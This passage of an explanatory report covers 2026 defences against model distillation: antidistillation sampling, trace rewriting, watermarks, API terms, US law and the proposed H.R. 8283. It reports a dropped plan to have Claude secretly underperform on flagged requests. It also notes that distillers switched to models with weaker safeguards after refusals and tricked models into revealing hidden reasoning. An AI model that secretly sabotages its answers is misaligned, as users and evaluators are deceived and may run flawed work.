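If a provider suspects a request, it can refuse, pass the request to a weaker model or deliberately give a worse answer. Refusal has worked at least once outside the laboratory, when safeguards made Zhipu give up on collecting Fable's hacking skills. But Zhipu's staff then switched to models whose safeguards they judged weaker. Javaheri and colleagues think such restrictions make sense in a sensitive field like hacking. A provider can hardly apply them to ordinary programming, which many customers pay for.

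The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. Three months before they published that advice, Anthropic had announced a similar measure for Fable 5 and quickly dropped it. According to the model's system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would secretly limit Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, and expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

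WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and said it would instead visibly pass flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. WinBuzzer describes the hidden measure as a defence against distillation, but the system card listed distillation among the areas where Anthropic's interventions would be visible to users.

Researchers objected that secretly worsened answers could distort their evaluations. The risk is greater with an agent, because a customer flagged by mistake might unknowingly run a deliberately flawed program. Openly switching the user to another model avoids this but lets the distiller see which requests trigger the defence. WinBuzzer adds that open switching may produce more false alarms while the classifiers improve.

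A distiller may also notice hidden changes to a model's answers. The three agencies write that Chinese developers have sophisticated ways of checking the quality of the text they collect and detecting countermeasures. Neither the agencies nor Anthropic has published evidence that altered answers have damaged a real competitor's model.

### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes the best-known method for altering responses. The method changes how the teacher chooses its tokens, so that the text remains useful to a reader but makes a student trained on it worse at a chosen task. If this worked well enough, a provider could show its model's full reasoning again.

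The provider doesn't know which student a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called the proxy. Let θ be the proxy's parameters and ℓ(θ) its loss on a set of reasoning problems, where a higher loss means worse performance. One training step on token k changes this loss by

Δ(k) = ℓ(θ + η · ∇ln p(k)) − ℓ(θ)

where p(k) is the proxy's probability for the token, ∇ln p(k) is the direction in which its parameters must move to make that token more likely, and η is the size of the step. A positive Δ means that learning this token would harm the proxy.

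Computing Δ directly would require a separate training step and a full test for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher writes one token. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For small steps, Δ(k) is approximately

η · (∇ℓ · ∇ln p(k))

The product in brackets is the same in either order, so it also measures how much more likely token k becomes when the proxy moves in the direction that makes it worse at the task. The provider computes g = ∇ℓ once and stores two copies of the proxy, one moved slightly in that direction and the other slightly in the opposite direction. With p₊ and p₋ as their probabilities and ε as the size of the move, the estimate is

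D(k) = (ln p₊(k) − ln p₋(k)) / 2ε

Running each copy once gives this value for every possible next token. The constant η disappears into the strength of the defence, λ, which the provider sets. If q(k) is the teacher's ordinary probability and τ is its sampling temperature, the new probability is proportional to

exp(ln q(k)/τ + λ · D(k))

The first term favours tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability, and the second favours tokens that would harm the proxy. The table applies the formula to the earlier `git` example, with τ = 1 and invented values for the second term.

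| Next token | Teacher's ordinary probability | λ · D | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| status | 0.700 | −0.5 | 0.474 |
| diff | 0.200 | 0 | 0.223 |
| show | 0.100 | +1.0 | 0.303 |

The teacher still writes "status" most often, but "show" is now three times as likely as before.

In the main experiments, the teacher was DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the proxy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With a mild setting of antidistillation sampling, the teacher's accuracy fell from 90% to 89% and the student's from 65% to 56%. On MMLU, the teacher normally scored 72% and its student up to 52%. Antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's score by about four points and the student's to as little as 40%. Raising the temperature instead, until the teacher lost the same amount, left the student at about 52%.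 The defence worked even though the proxy and the student came from different model families.

Making the traces useless to the student on school mathematics lowered the teacher's own accuracy much further, to about 70%. The method also roughly doubles the computation needed to generate text when the proxy is half the teacher's size. In a talk about the paper, co-author Kolter (2025) called the method "not a practical approach yet".

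The damage can also be visible. Kolter showed a trace in which a problem about middle school students' money suddenly mentioned computer jargon, XML-RPC codes. He expected that a distiller could use filters to get round the defence. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found traces that switched to another language after an English question. The final answers could still be correct, so testing only the teacher's accuracy would not detect the harm to honest users who read the traces.

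### Defences against students that keep training

Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on a half-billion-parameter Qwen student at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. All three harmed the student's performance after SFT. After RL, the students trained at the two lower strengths scored almost as well as one trained on clean traces, and better than one trained with RL alone. The damage lasted only at the highest strength, where the teacher also performed very poorly.

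They also found that settings strong enough to hurt the student usually hurt the teacher considerably, a less encouraging result than Savani and colleagues' one-point loss. The two groups used different models, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But even the mildest setting in the RL experiment would probably reduce accuracy more than a commercial provider could accept.

A distiller can adapt in other ways. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) found that students that adapted to the defence recovered substantially more ability than standard tests suggested. The paper's own defence combines the teacher's probabilities with those of a proxy model as the teacher generates text. Against students that adapted, it was nearly as effective as defences that need more compute, and it left the teacher's reasoning easier to read.

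*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) takes a simpler approach. The teacher writes its reasoning normally, then a language model is prompted to rewrite it while keeping the answer correct and the argument coherent. The paper reports a strong effect on students without reducing the teacher's accuracy, and sometimes improving it. This avoids the main drawback of antidistillation sampling, but the provider has to generate a second version of the text. Javaheri and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested a defence after RL, so it is unclear whether the effect would last.

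*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes changing only a few influential parts of a trace, also to keep it readable. However, most of these methods protect reasoning traces, which closed providers already hide. Applying them to an agent's commands would be harder, since changing one word can break a command.

### Watermarks that survive in a student

A watermark may help a provider show that distillation happened, but it doesn't prevent it. In one common design, the provider uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary in half at each position, and the teacher slightly favours one half. A reader shouldn't notice, but a student trained on enough of the text may learn some of the same preference.

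Suppose that an unmarked model chooses favoured tokens 50% of the time and a suspected student does so 52% of the time. Over 10,000 tokens, the student's excess, measured in standard deviations, is

(5,200 − 5,000) / √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 4

If the choices were independent, an unmarked model would reach this value by chance about once in 30,000 tests. With 1,000 tokens, the same 2-point preference would give a value of 1.3, which is weak evidence. A provider therefore needs to collect a lot of the student's text, preferably from a downloaded copy of the model.

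*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* also used its rewritten traces to watermark the student model. It reports that the watermark can be detected very reliably, with essentially no false alarms. The answers stayed correct, so the main drawback for honest users is the rewriting itself.

Watermarks may not survive a distiller's data cleaning. Javaheri and colleagues note that methods based on subtle patterns in text often fail when someone rephrases it, and Zhipu used Claude to clean text it had already collected. Commands and code are also harder to watermark than prose because far fewer wordings work. Even a clear match would show only that the teacher's text had reached the student, not who had collected it, since the text could have come through a reseller or a public dataset. Anthropic's published case against the Chinese developers doesn't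 mention a watermark.

### Actions that customers need to see

Removing useful information from an answer hurts honest customers as well as distillers. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof. A researcher needs its steps to use the result, but a competitor could train a model on them. Similarly, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that distillers can ask a model to explain how it grades an answer, but an honest developer may need that explanation to check the grade.

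An agent that uses a customer's own tools still has to send readable commands, and these can be valuable training data even without the hidden reasoning. Ahmad and colleagues showed this with non-thinking trajectories. Those trajectories also contained the teacher's visible comments, the kind of text that Anthropic has started to paraphrase.

Customers also use those comments to supervise the agent. *Fable 5 as an agent*, a developer's complaint, quotes an Amazon guide to explain why comments between Fable 5's tool calls arrived as summaries. The developer found no way to opt out and concluded that only the text at the end of a turn was certain to arrive as Claude wrote it. Mowshowitz accepts this loss as necessary to prevent distillation, but without the full comments, customers have a harder time stopping an agent that has misunderstood its task. A provider could also hide the agent's commands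 by running them on its own computers. The customer would then have to trust the finished work without seeing how the agent produced it.

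## API terms, the law and government measures

Providers cannot hide all of the output their customers pay for, so they also rely on rules about how customers may use it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from training competing models on it. Their contracts give them a good claim against a customer who breaks this rule, but they have a much weaker claim against someone who gets the output second-hand, and almost none against a developer who uses an open-weight teacher. The main bill in Congress would add sanctions, but only against foreigners, and it had not passed by mid-November 2026.

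### What the providers forbid

The table compares the three companies' terms for businesses and developers, as they stood in 2025.

| Provider | Forbidden use | Related limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Using output to develop AI models that compete with its products | Customers may train classifiers and similar models for their own use, and fine-tune OpenAI's own models |
| Anthropic | Accessing the service to build a competing product, including by training competing models | Customers may not help anyone else to do so, or use Claude outside supported countries |
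| Google (Gemini API) | Using the service to develop competing models | Customers may not try to extract or replicate the underlying models |

Lambert's *The distillation panic*, published in Interconnects, describes the providers' 2026 terms similarly. The terms bind the customer who accepts them, and a provider that finds a breach can suspend or close the account and sue for breach of contract.

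The difference in wording between OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses could matter if a company uses a model for a year to write ordinary software, then trains a rival coding agent on the saved sessions. OpenAI's clause clearly covers this because it restricts the use of output. Anthropic's clause restricts access for a forbidden purpose, so the company could argue that its purpose was legitimate when it used Claude.

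"Competing" is also vague. A small coding agent for sale competes with Claude Code, but it is less clear whether a model that sorts one company's invoices competes with anything. Lambert gives the example of olmOCR, a model that turns PDFs into clean text. A developer might train such a model on GPT's outputs, run it on a huge number of documents, and pretrain a new language model on the results. Lambert asks whether the final model has been distilled from GPT, and the answer isn't obvious from the terms.

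None of the three companies claims to own what its model writes for a customer. Anthropic assigns any rights it has in the output to the customer, if the customer complies with its terms. The ban on training is therefore mostly a contractual restriction on how customers use text that belongs to them.

### What open-weight licences allow

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, and expressly allowed people to distil it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has a modified MIT licence, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5*. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* describes the modification for an earlier Kimi model, which requires a company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue or 100 million monthly users to display the model's name prominently in its product.

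Some open-weight licences place conditions on student models. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence allows training on the model's outputs, but requires the name of any student released to others to begin with "Llama". Under Google's original terms for Gemma, a student trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly counted as a derivative of Gemma, so Google's use restrictions applied to it too.

Future Chinese models may come with tighter terms. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced models. A new licence normally doesn't change the terms for weights already released, so a builder could keep using an older model.

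### How the law applies to three users

No court appears to have decided whether distilling a language model without permission is unlawful. The table gives a rough judgement of how strong a provider's claims would be in the United States.

| Type of claim | Customer who accepted the terms | Person who bought or downloaded transcripts | Builder using an open-weight teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Strong | Weak, unless the buyer arranged the breach | None with the closed provider |
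| Copyright | Weak | Weak | Very weak |
| Trade secrets | Weak for ordinary answers, arguable for hidden reasoning | Arguable if the buyer had reason to know the source | Very weak |
| Computer access | Weak with an honest account, stronger after a ban | Weak | None |

### A customer who signed the terms

If an American start-up opens an ordinary Claude account, pays for 50,000 trajectories and trains a coding agent on them for sale, Anthropic's best claim is breach of contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence against a man who had bought a telephone directory on disc and put the listings online. The court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings, but held him to his agreement not to use them commercially. A provider would argue that its position is the same, because it sells access on the condition that the customer doesn't use the results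 to compete.

The start-up's best reply is that federal copyright law overrides a contract that only tries to control copying. In 2022 an appeals court rejected a contract claim against Google on this ground. The claim came from Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics, but its terms forbade commercial copying, and it had hidden a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in the text to catch anyone who copied it. A provider could argue that its case is different because it sells a service to identified customers and restricts a particular use of the text, whereas Genius published the lyrics for anyone to read. Courts disagree on how far copyright law overrides contracts, but a provider's position is about as strong as it can be when a paying customer has signed the agreement.

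Even if the provider wins, it may struggle to prove how much it lost. The start-up paid for every token, so the provider would have to show that it lost customers to the student model.

Copyright protects model developers less well than their API terms do. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that American copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office concluded the same year that writing a prompt does not normally make someone the author of the result. If nobody owns a copyright in Claude's answer, training on the answer cannot infringe it. Some other countries grant copyright in AI output more readily. A Beijing court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image in 2023, but it gave the rights to the person who had written the prompts. Applied to distillation, that reasoning would favour the distiller, who writes the prompts.

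A provider could try to show that some of the model's output is human work, such as code that its engineers wrote and the model repeated. The start-up would then argue that training on it is fair use, an exception to copyright. In 2025 a judge accepted this argument from Anthropic, holding that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but did not excuse the company's collection of pirated copies. Earlier that year, another judge rejected a fair use defense from Ross Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's summaries of legal points to train its own legal search tool. The provider would point out that Ross competed directly with Westlaw, and the start-up would answer that human editors had written Westlaw's summaries.

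A trade secret claim requires information that is valuable because it is secret, reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and improper means of obtaining it. Ordinary model outputs are hard to call secret when the provider sells them to anyone with an account. The federal statute also excludes reverse engineering from improper means, and distillation resembles reverse engineering.

The provider's strongest argument concerns hidden reasoning, which it encrypts or summarises to keep it from customers. Someone who uses deceptive prompts to extract that text can less easily claim to have studied only what the provider sold. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court also held that using a bot to take a very large number of insurance quotes could be improper, even though anyone could look up individual quotes. But those quotes all came from Compulife's database, and a model provider would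 need to identify a comparable secret and show that the model's answers had disclosed it.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law on hacking, forbids access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who was entitled to search a database did not break this law by searching it for an improper purpose. The start-up is in a similar position if it opens its account honestly but uses it for a purpose the API terms forbid.

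It is less clear whether using false accounts violates computer-access law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a trial court held that researchers would not commit a crime merely by creating fake profiles in breach of a website's terms. But in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found a company liable because it kept accessing Facebook after a formal demand to stop and got round a technical block. A distiller that moves to new accounts after a ban is much closer to Power Ventures, and one that uses stolen API keys is closer still. Computer-access law is therefore more useful against the campaigns that Anthropic describes than against an honest customer who breaks the terms.

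### A buyer or downloader of transcripts

A person who downloads a public dataset of conversations with Claude usually has no contract with Anthropic. The Vicuna team similarly trained on ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT. The court in *ProCD* enforced the licence on the reasoning that a contract, unlike a copyright, affects only its parties. The provider probably has no copyright in the text either, so the downloader is in a fairly strong position.

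The buyer's legal position is different if it arranged for someone to collect the text. American law allows a company to sue an outsider who knowingly induces someone to break a contract with that company. A developer that pays a reseller to collect trajectories from Claude is an obvious target for such a claim, unlike a student who later finds the same file online. A developer that owns the reseller, as Anthropic says MiniMax did, would struggle to argue that it is an outsider.

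Knowledge also matters under the trade secret statute, which covers anyone who acquires a secret with reason to know that someone else obtained it improperly. After the public accusations of 2026, a company that bought cheap transcripts containing Claude's hidden reasoning would have trouble claiming ignorance. It could still argue that the text contains no trade secret, or that any secret stopped being one once the transcripts were widely available.

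A buyer of transcripts does not access the provider's computers, so a computer-access claim against the buyer would have to rest on their part in someone else's intrusion. The transcripts can also cause other legal problems because they may contain names, passwords or business documents from people who never agreed to their sale. A small builder is more likely to breach privacy law by buying transcripts than by training on synthetic coding tasks it created itself.

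Many buyers also have accounts with the provider. Their contract doesn't obviously cover text from elsewhere, but the provider can still close the account.

### A builder using an open-weight teacher

Thinking Machines Lab confirms that it began post-training Inkling, a model it released in July 2026, with SFT on synthetic data from "open-weights models including Kimi K2.5". The company did its own pretraining, on 45 trillion tokens. It says the initial SFT used only a small fraction of the compute, and that most went into RL, in which the model made more than 30 million attempts.

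Inkling matched or slightly beat Kimi K2.5 on two coding tests, scoring 77.6% against 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 54.3% against 50.7% on SWE-bench Pro, and led by 12.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Inkling had so much RL after SFT that these scores don't show how much Kimi contributed to its performance. Willison notes that Inkling also has a permissive licence, Apache 2.0, so other developers can train on its outputs.

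Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, a month before Anthropic accused Moonshot of collecting Claude's outputs. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on some of those outputs, Inkling may have learned a little from Claude indirectly, which could be a problem.

Anthropic would have difficulty basing a claim against Thinking Machines on this. A builder that only downloads Kimi's weights makes no agreement with Anthropic over them and never accesses its computers. Anthropic's strongest argument is that Moonshot could not license rights it did not have. Moonshot's MIT licence cannot cancel Anthropic's rights, and Anthropic assigns its rights in Claude's output only to customers who comply with its terms. But this argument helps only if Anthropic has a right in the text that extends to a second model. Copyright is unlikely to provide one, because Claude's text probably has no copyright and Kimi generates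 new text. A trade secret claim would require Anthropic to identify a secret that survived two rounds of training and the public release of Kimi's weights.

Distilling from an open-weight teacher is therefore by far the safest route for a small builder who reads the teacher's licence. Lambert adds that strong open-weight teachers weaken the charge of "distillation washing", because developers no longer need the Claude or GPT APIs. Government restrictions on dealings with the company that made the teacher could still interfere with this route.

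### Enforcement so far

For years the providers did little to enforce their bans. Companies lost access in at least two prominent cases before the accusations against Chinese developers, although Lambert counts only one. OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account in December 2023, after The Verge reported that ByteDance was using OpenAI's technology to develop its own model. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms.

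Other large companies have distilled rivals' models too. In the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk first said that AI companies generally distil one another's models, then answered "Partly." Lambert thinks most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini in some way. He also says the Olmo models he worked on learned from both open and closed models.

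Small builders have had little to fear in practice. Stanford openly published Alpaca's data and method in 2023, restricted the model to academic use, and faced no known lawsuit. According to Lambert, open-source developers used to worry that providers would cut them off, but this hardly ever happened. Losing an account is still a real risk for a team whose engineers depend on Claude for daily work.

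Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have answered the 2026 campaigns with bans, public accusations and appeals to government, but no lawsuits. A lawsuit would be difficult even with good evidence. The accused developers are mostly outside the reach of American courts, and the provider would have to disclose some of its private logs and detection methods. It might also have to argue against its own defence in other cases, since American AI companies face several lawsuits from publishers and artists who say the companies trained on their work without permission or payment (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

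The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) that the laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably not enough against large, state-affiliated campaigns. Its larger complaint is that existing law gives the government no systematic way to share intelligence with AI companies, designate offenders or coordinate with allies.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

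On 15 April 2026, Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) to fill these gaps (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 after a session on 22 April, according to IAPS. On 23 April, the White House issued NSTM-4, its memo on foreign distillation campaigns.

The bill would work in four steps:

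1. Within 180 days, the State Department would lead an assessment of which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks" or supplied fraudulent accounts.
2. It would publish a list of the attackers, and each name could stay online for up to five years.
3. Within 210 days of the bill becoming law, a committee of several agencies would vote on adding certain offenders to the Entity List. American exporters need a licence to supply companies on that list.
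4. The president could freeze the offenders' property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with them.

The definition of an attack covers anyone who extracts a closed model's capabilities without authorisation, in order to develop or improve another model, by getting round access controls, using fraudulent credentials, or breaking terms that specifically prohibit such training. A customer who broke such terms would therefore meet the definition even without fraud. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of requests, or from how closely they matched another model's development schedule.

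The sanctions apply only to foreigners, so an American start-up would not face them. The bill counts any foreign person who carries out an attack as an "entity of concern", not only those from China and Russia. A London start-up that trained a small agent on Claude in breach of Anthropic's terms could therefore be put on the same public list as Alibaba.

The bill is weaker against past campaigns than it looks. Read literally, it requires a vote on the Entity List only for attacks that occur after the first assessment is complete. If officials finished that assessment on day 180, the vote would cover about 30 days of new conduct. The president could freeze property over earlier attacks, but would not have to.

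*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, summarises critics' main proposals for changing the bill's definition and its treatment of evidence. Critics argue that private terms are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they vary and can change often, so the definition should require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each party it names, since it might otherwise rely too heavily on what AI companies tell it. The bill, by contrast, forbids officials to publish a company's confidential information without the company's permission.

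In June, Huizenga tried to attach nearly the same text to a larger bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). This version made the Commerce Department, instead of the State Department, responsible for the assessment and the list, but kept the broad definition. On 15 November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to enact the proposal, so it had evidently not become law by then. Hansen argues that slowing foreign developers would give American companies more time to make their models safe. The bill lapses if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

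### Voluntary guidance and shared intelligence

In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed a narrower bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It would also create a forum for governments and companies to develop standards for using AI in cyberdefence.

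Johnson reports that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models. NIST's definition might be better than the one in H.R. 8283, since NIST could consult engineers before writing it. But if Congress passed both bills unchanged, the government might have two definitions.

Harrigan told Johnson that foreign developers can stay six to twelve months behind the United States by distilling American models for "5 to 10%" of the spending. That would be a ten- to twentyfold saving, which seems high compared with Epoch AI's tentative estimate of less than tenfold. However, that estimate covers only compute.

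According to his office, Congressman Whitesides also supports a separate proposal with Senator Adam Schiff to let companies share more information about distillation and other threats. Just Security describes uncertainty over antitrust law as an obstacle to such cooperation. Rival companies that jointly decide which customers to refuse could look like a cartel, even when they are trying to stop the same fraudulent accounts. Clear legal permission would help providers find distillers who spread their requests over several services, without restricting people who train models any further.

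### Sanctions, chips and the House report

The Commerce Department can put a company on the Entity List without H.R. 8283. As of 15 October, it had not done so over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou expected a mix of technical defences, limits on government purchases and support for American open models rather than a general ban.

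Zhipu's experience suggests that adding a company to the Entity List would have limited effect. Zhipu was already on the list when, according to Anthropic, it collected millions of exchanges with Claude. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that NIST found Zhipu's newest model to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. A listing makes it harder for a company to buy American technology, but it doesn't stop a reseller from passing on a model's outputs.

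IAPS points to another existing law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. It provides for sanctions against foreigners who commit or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The government could use it without waiting for Congress, but would have to treat the distilled material as a trade secret, and that claim is one of the weaker points in the providers' legal case.

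The strongest measure already in force concerns computing power. The Business Times reports that since 19 November the Commerce Department has required licences intended to restrict Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The rule also limits how much collected text a company can train on, although it is not about distillation. Four days after it took effect, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, while the much larger GLM-5.5 remained unfinished.

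The House committees' November report groups its recommendations under five headings: building American alternatives, finding out which Chinese models are in use, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, imposing costs for illicit extraction, and setting durable rules with allies. The committees gave the most space, about five pages, to information sharing and defences, where the measures resemble the October bill and the Schiff proposal. The part on imposing costs runs to about one page.

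### Lambert's objection and the providers' reply

In *The distillation panic*, Lambert accepts that the United States should stop people from hacking APIs or tricking models into revealing hidden reasoning. He objects to calling this "distillation", because researchers and small companies use distillation every day. He would call the misconduct jailbreaking or abuse instead. He fears that lawmakers will otherwise write rules that discourage ordinary research, while Chinese developers carry on regardless.

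He worries most about Chinese open-weight models. He doesn't expect Congress to ban them outright, but thinks that legal uncertainty or burdensome requirements could have a similar effect on academics and small companies. He estimates that replacing these models with widely used American ones would take at least six months, during which many researchers would switch to closed platforms or other subjects. Inkling makes the loss of Chinese models somewhat less serious, though its own post-training began with outputs from Chinese models.

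Anthropic says it has never condemned distillation itself. In its statement accusing the three Chinese companies, it called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and objected to competitors who use it illicitly. H.R. 8283 similarly excludes any training that the model's owner has authorised.

This reply is a better defence of the word than of the rule. Providers decide what to authorise, and their terms forbid even customers who pay full price and use their real names from training competing models. Under H.R. 8283, a foreign university that did so could face sanctions meant for industrial campaigns.

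A definition based on fraud would avoid that result and still cover most of what Anthropic says the Chinese developers did. It would need a separate provision for those who buy transcripts, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. The current bill may also miss these buyers, because it defines an attack by how someone queries the model, and they can get transcripts without querying it.
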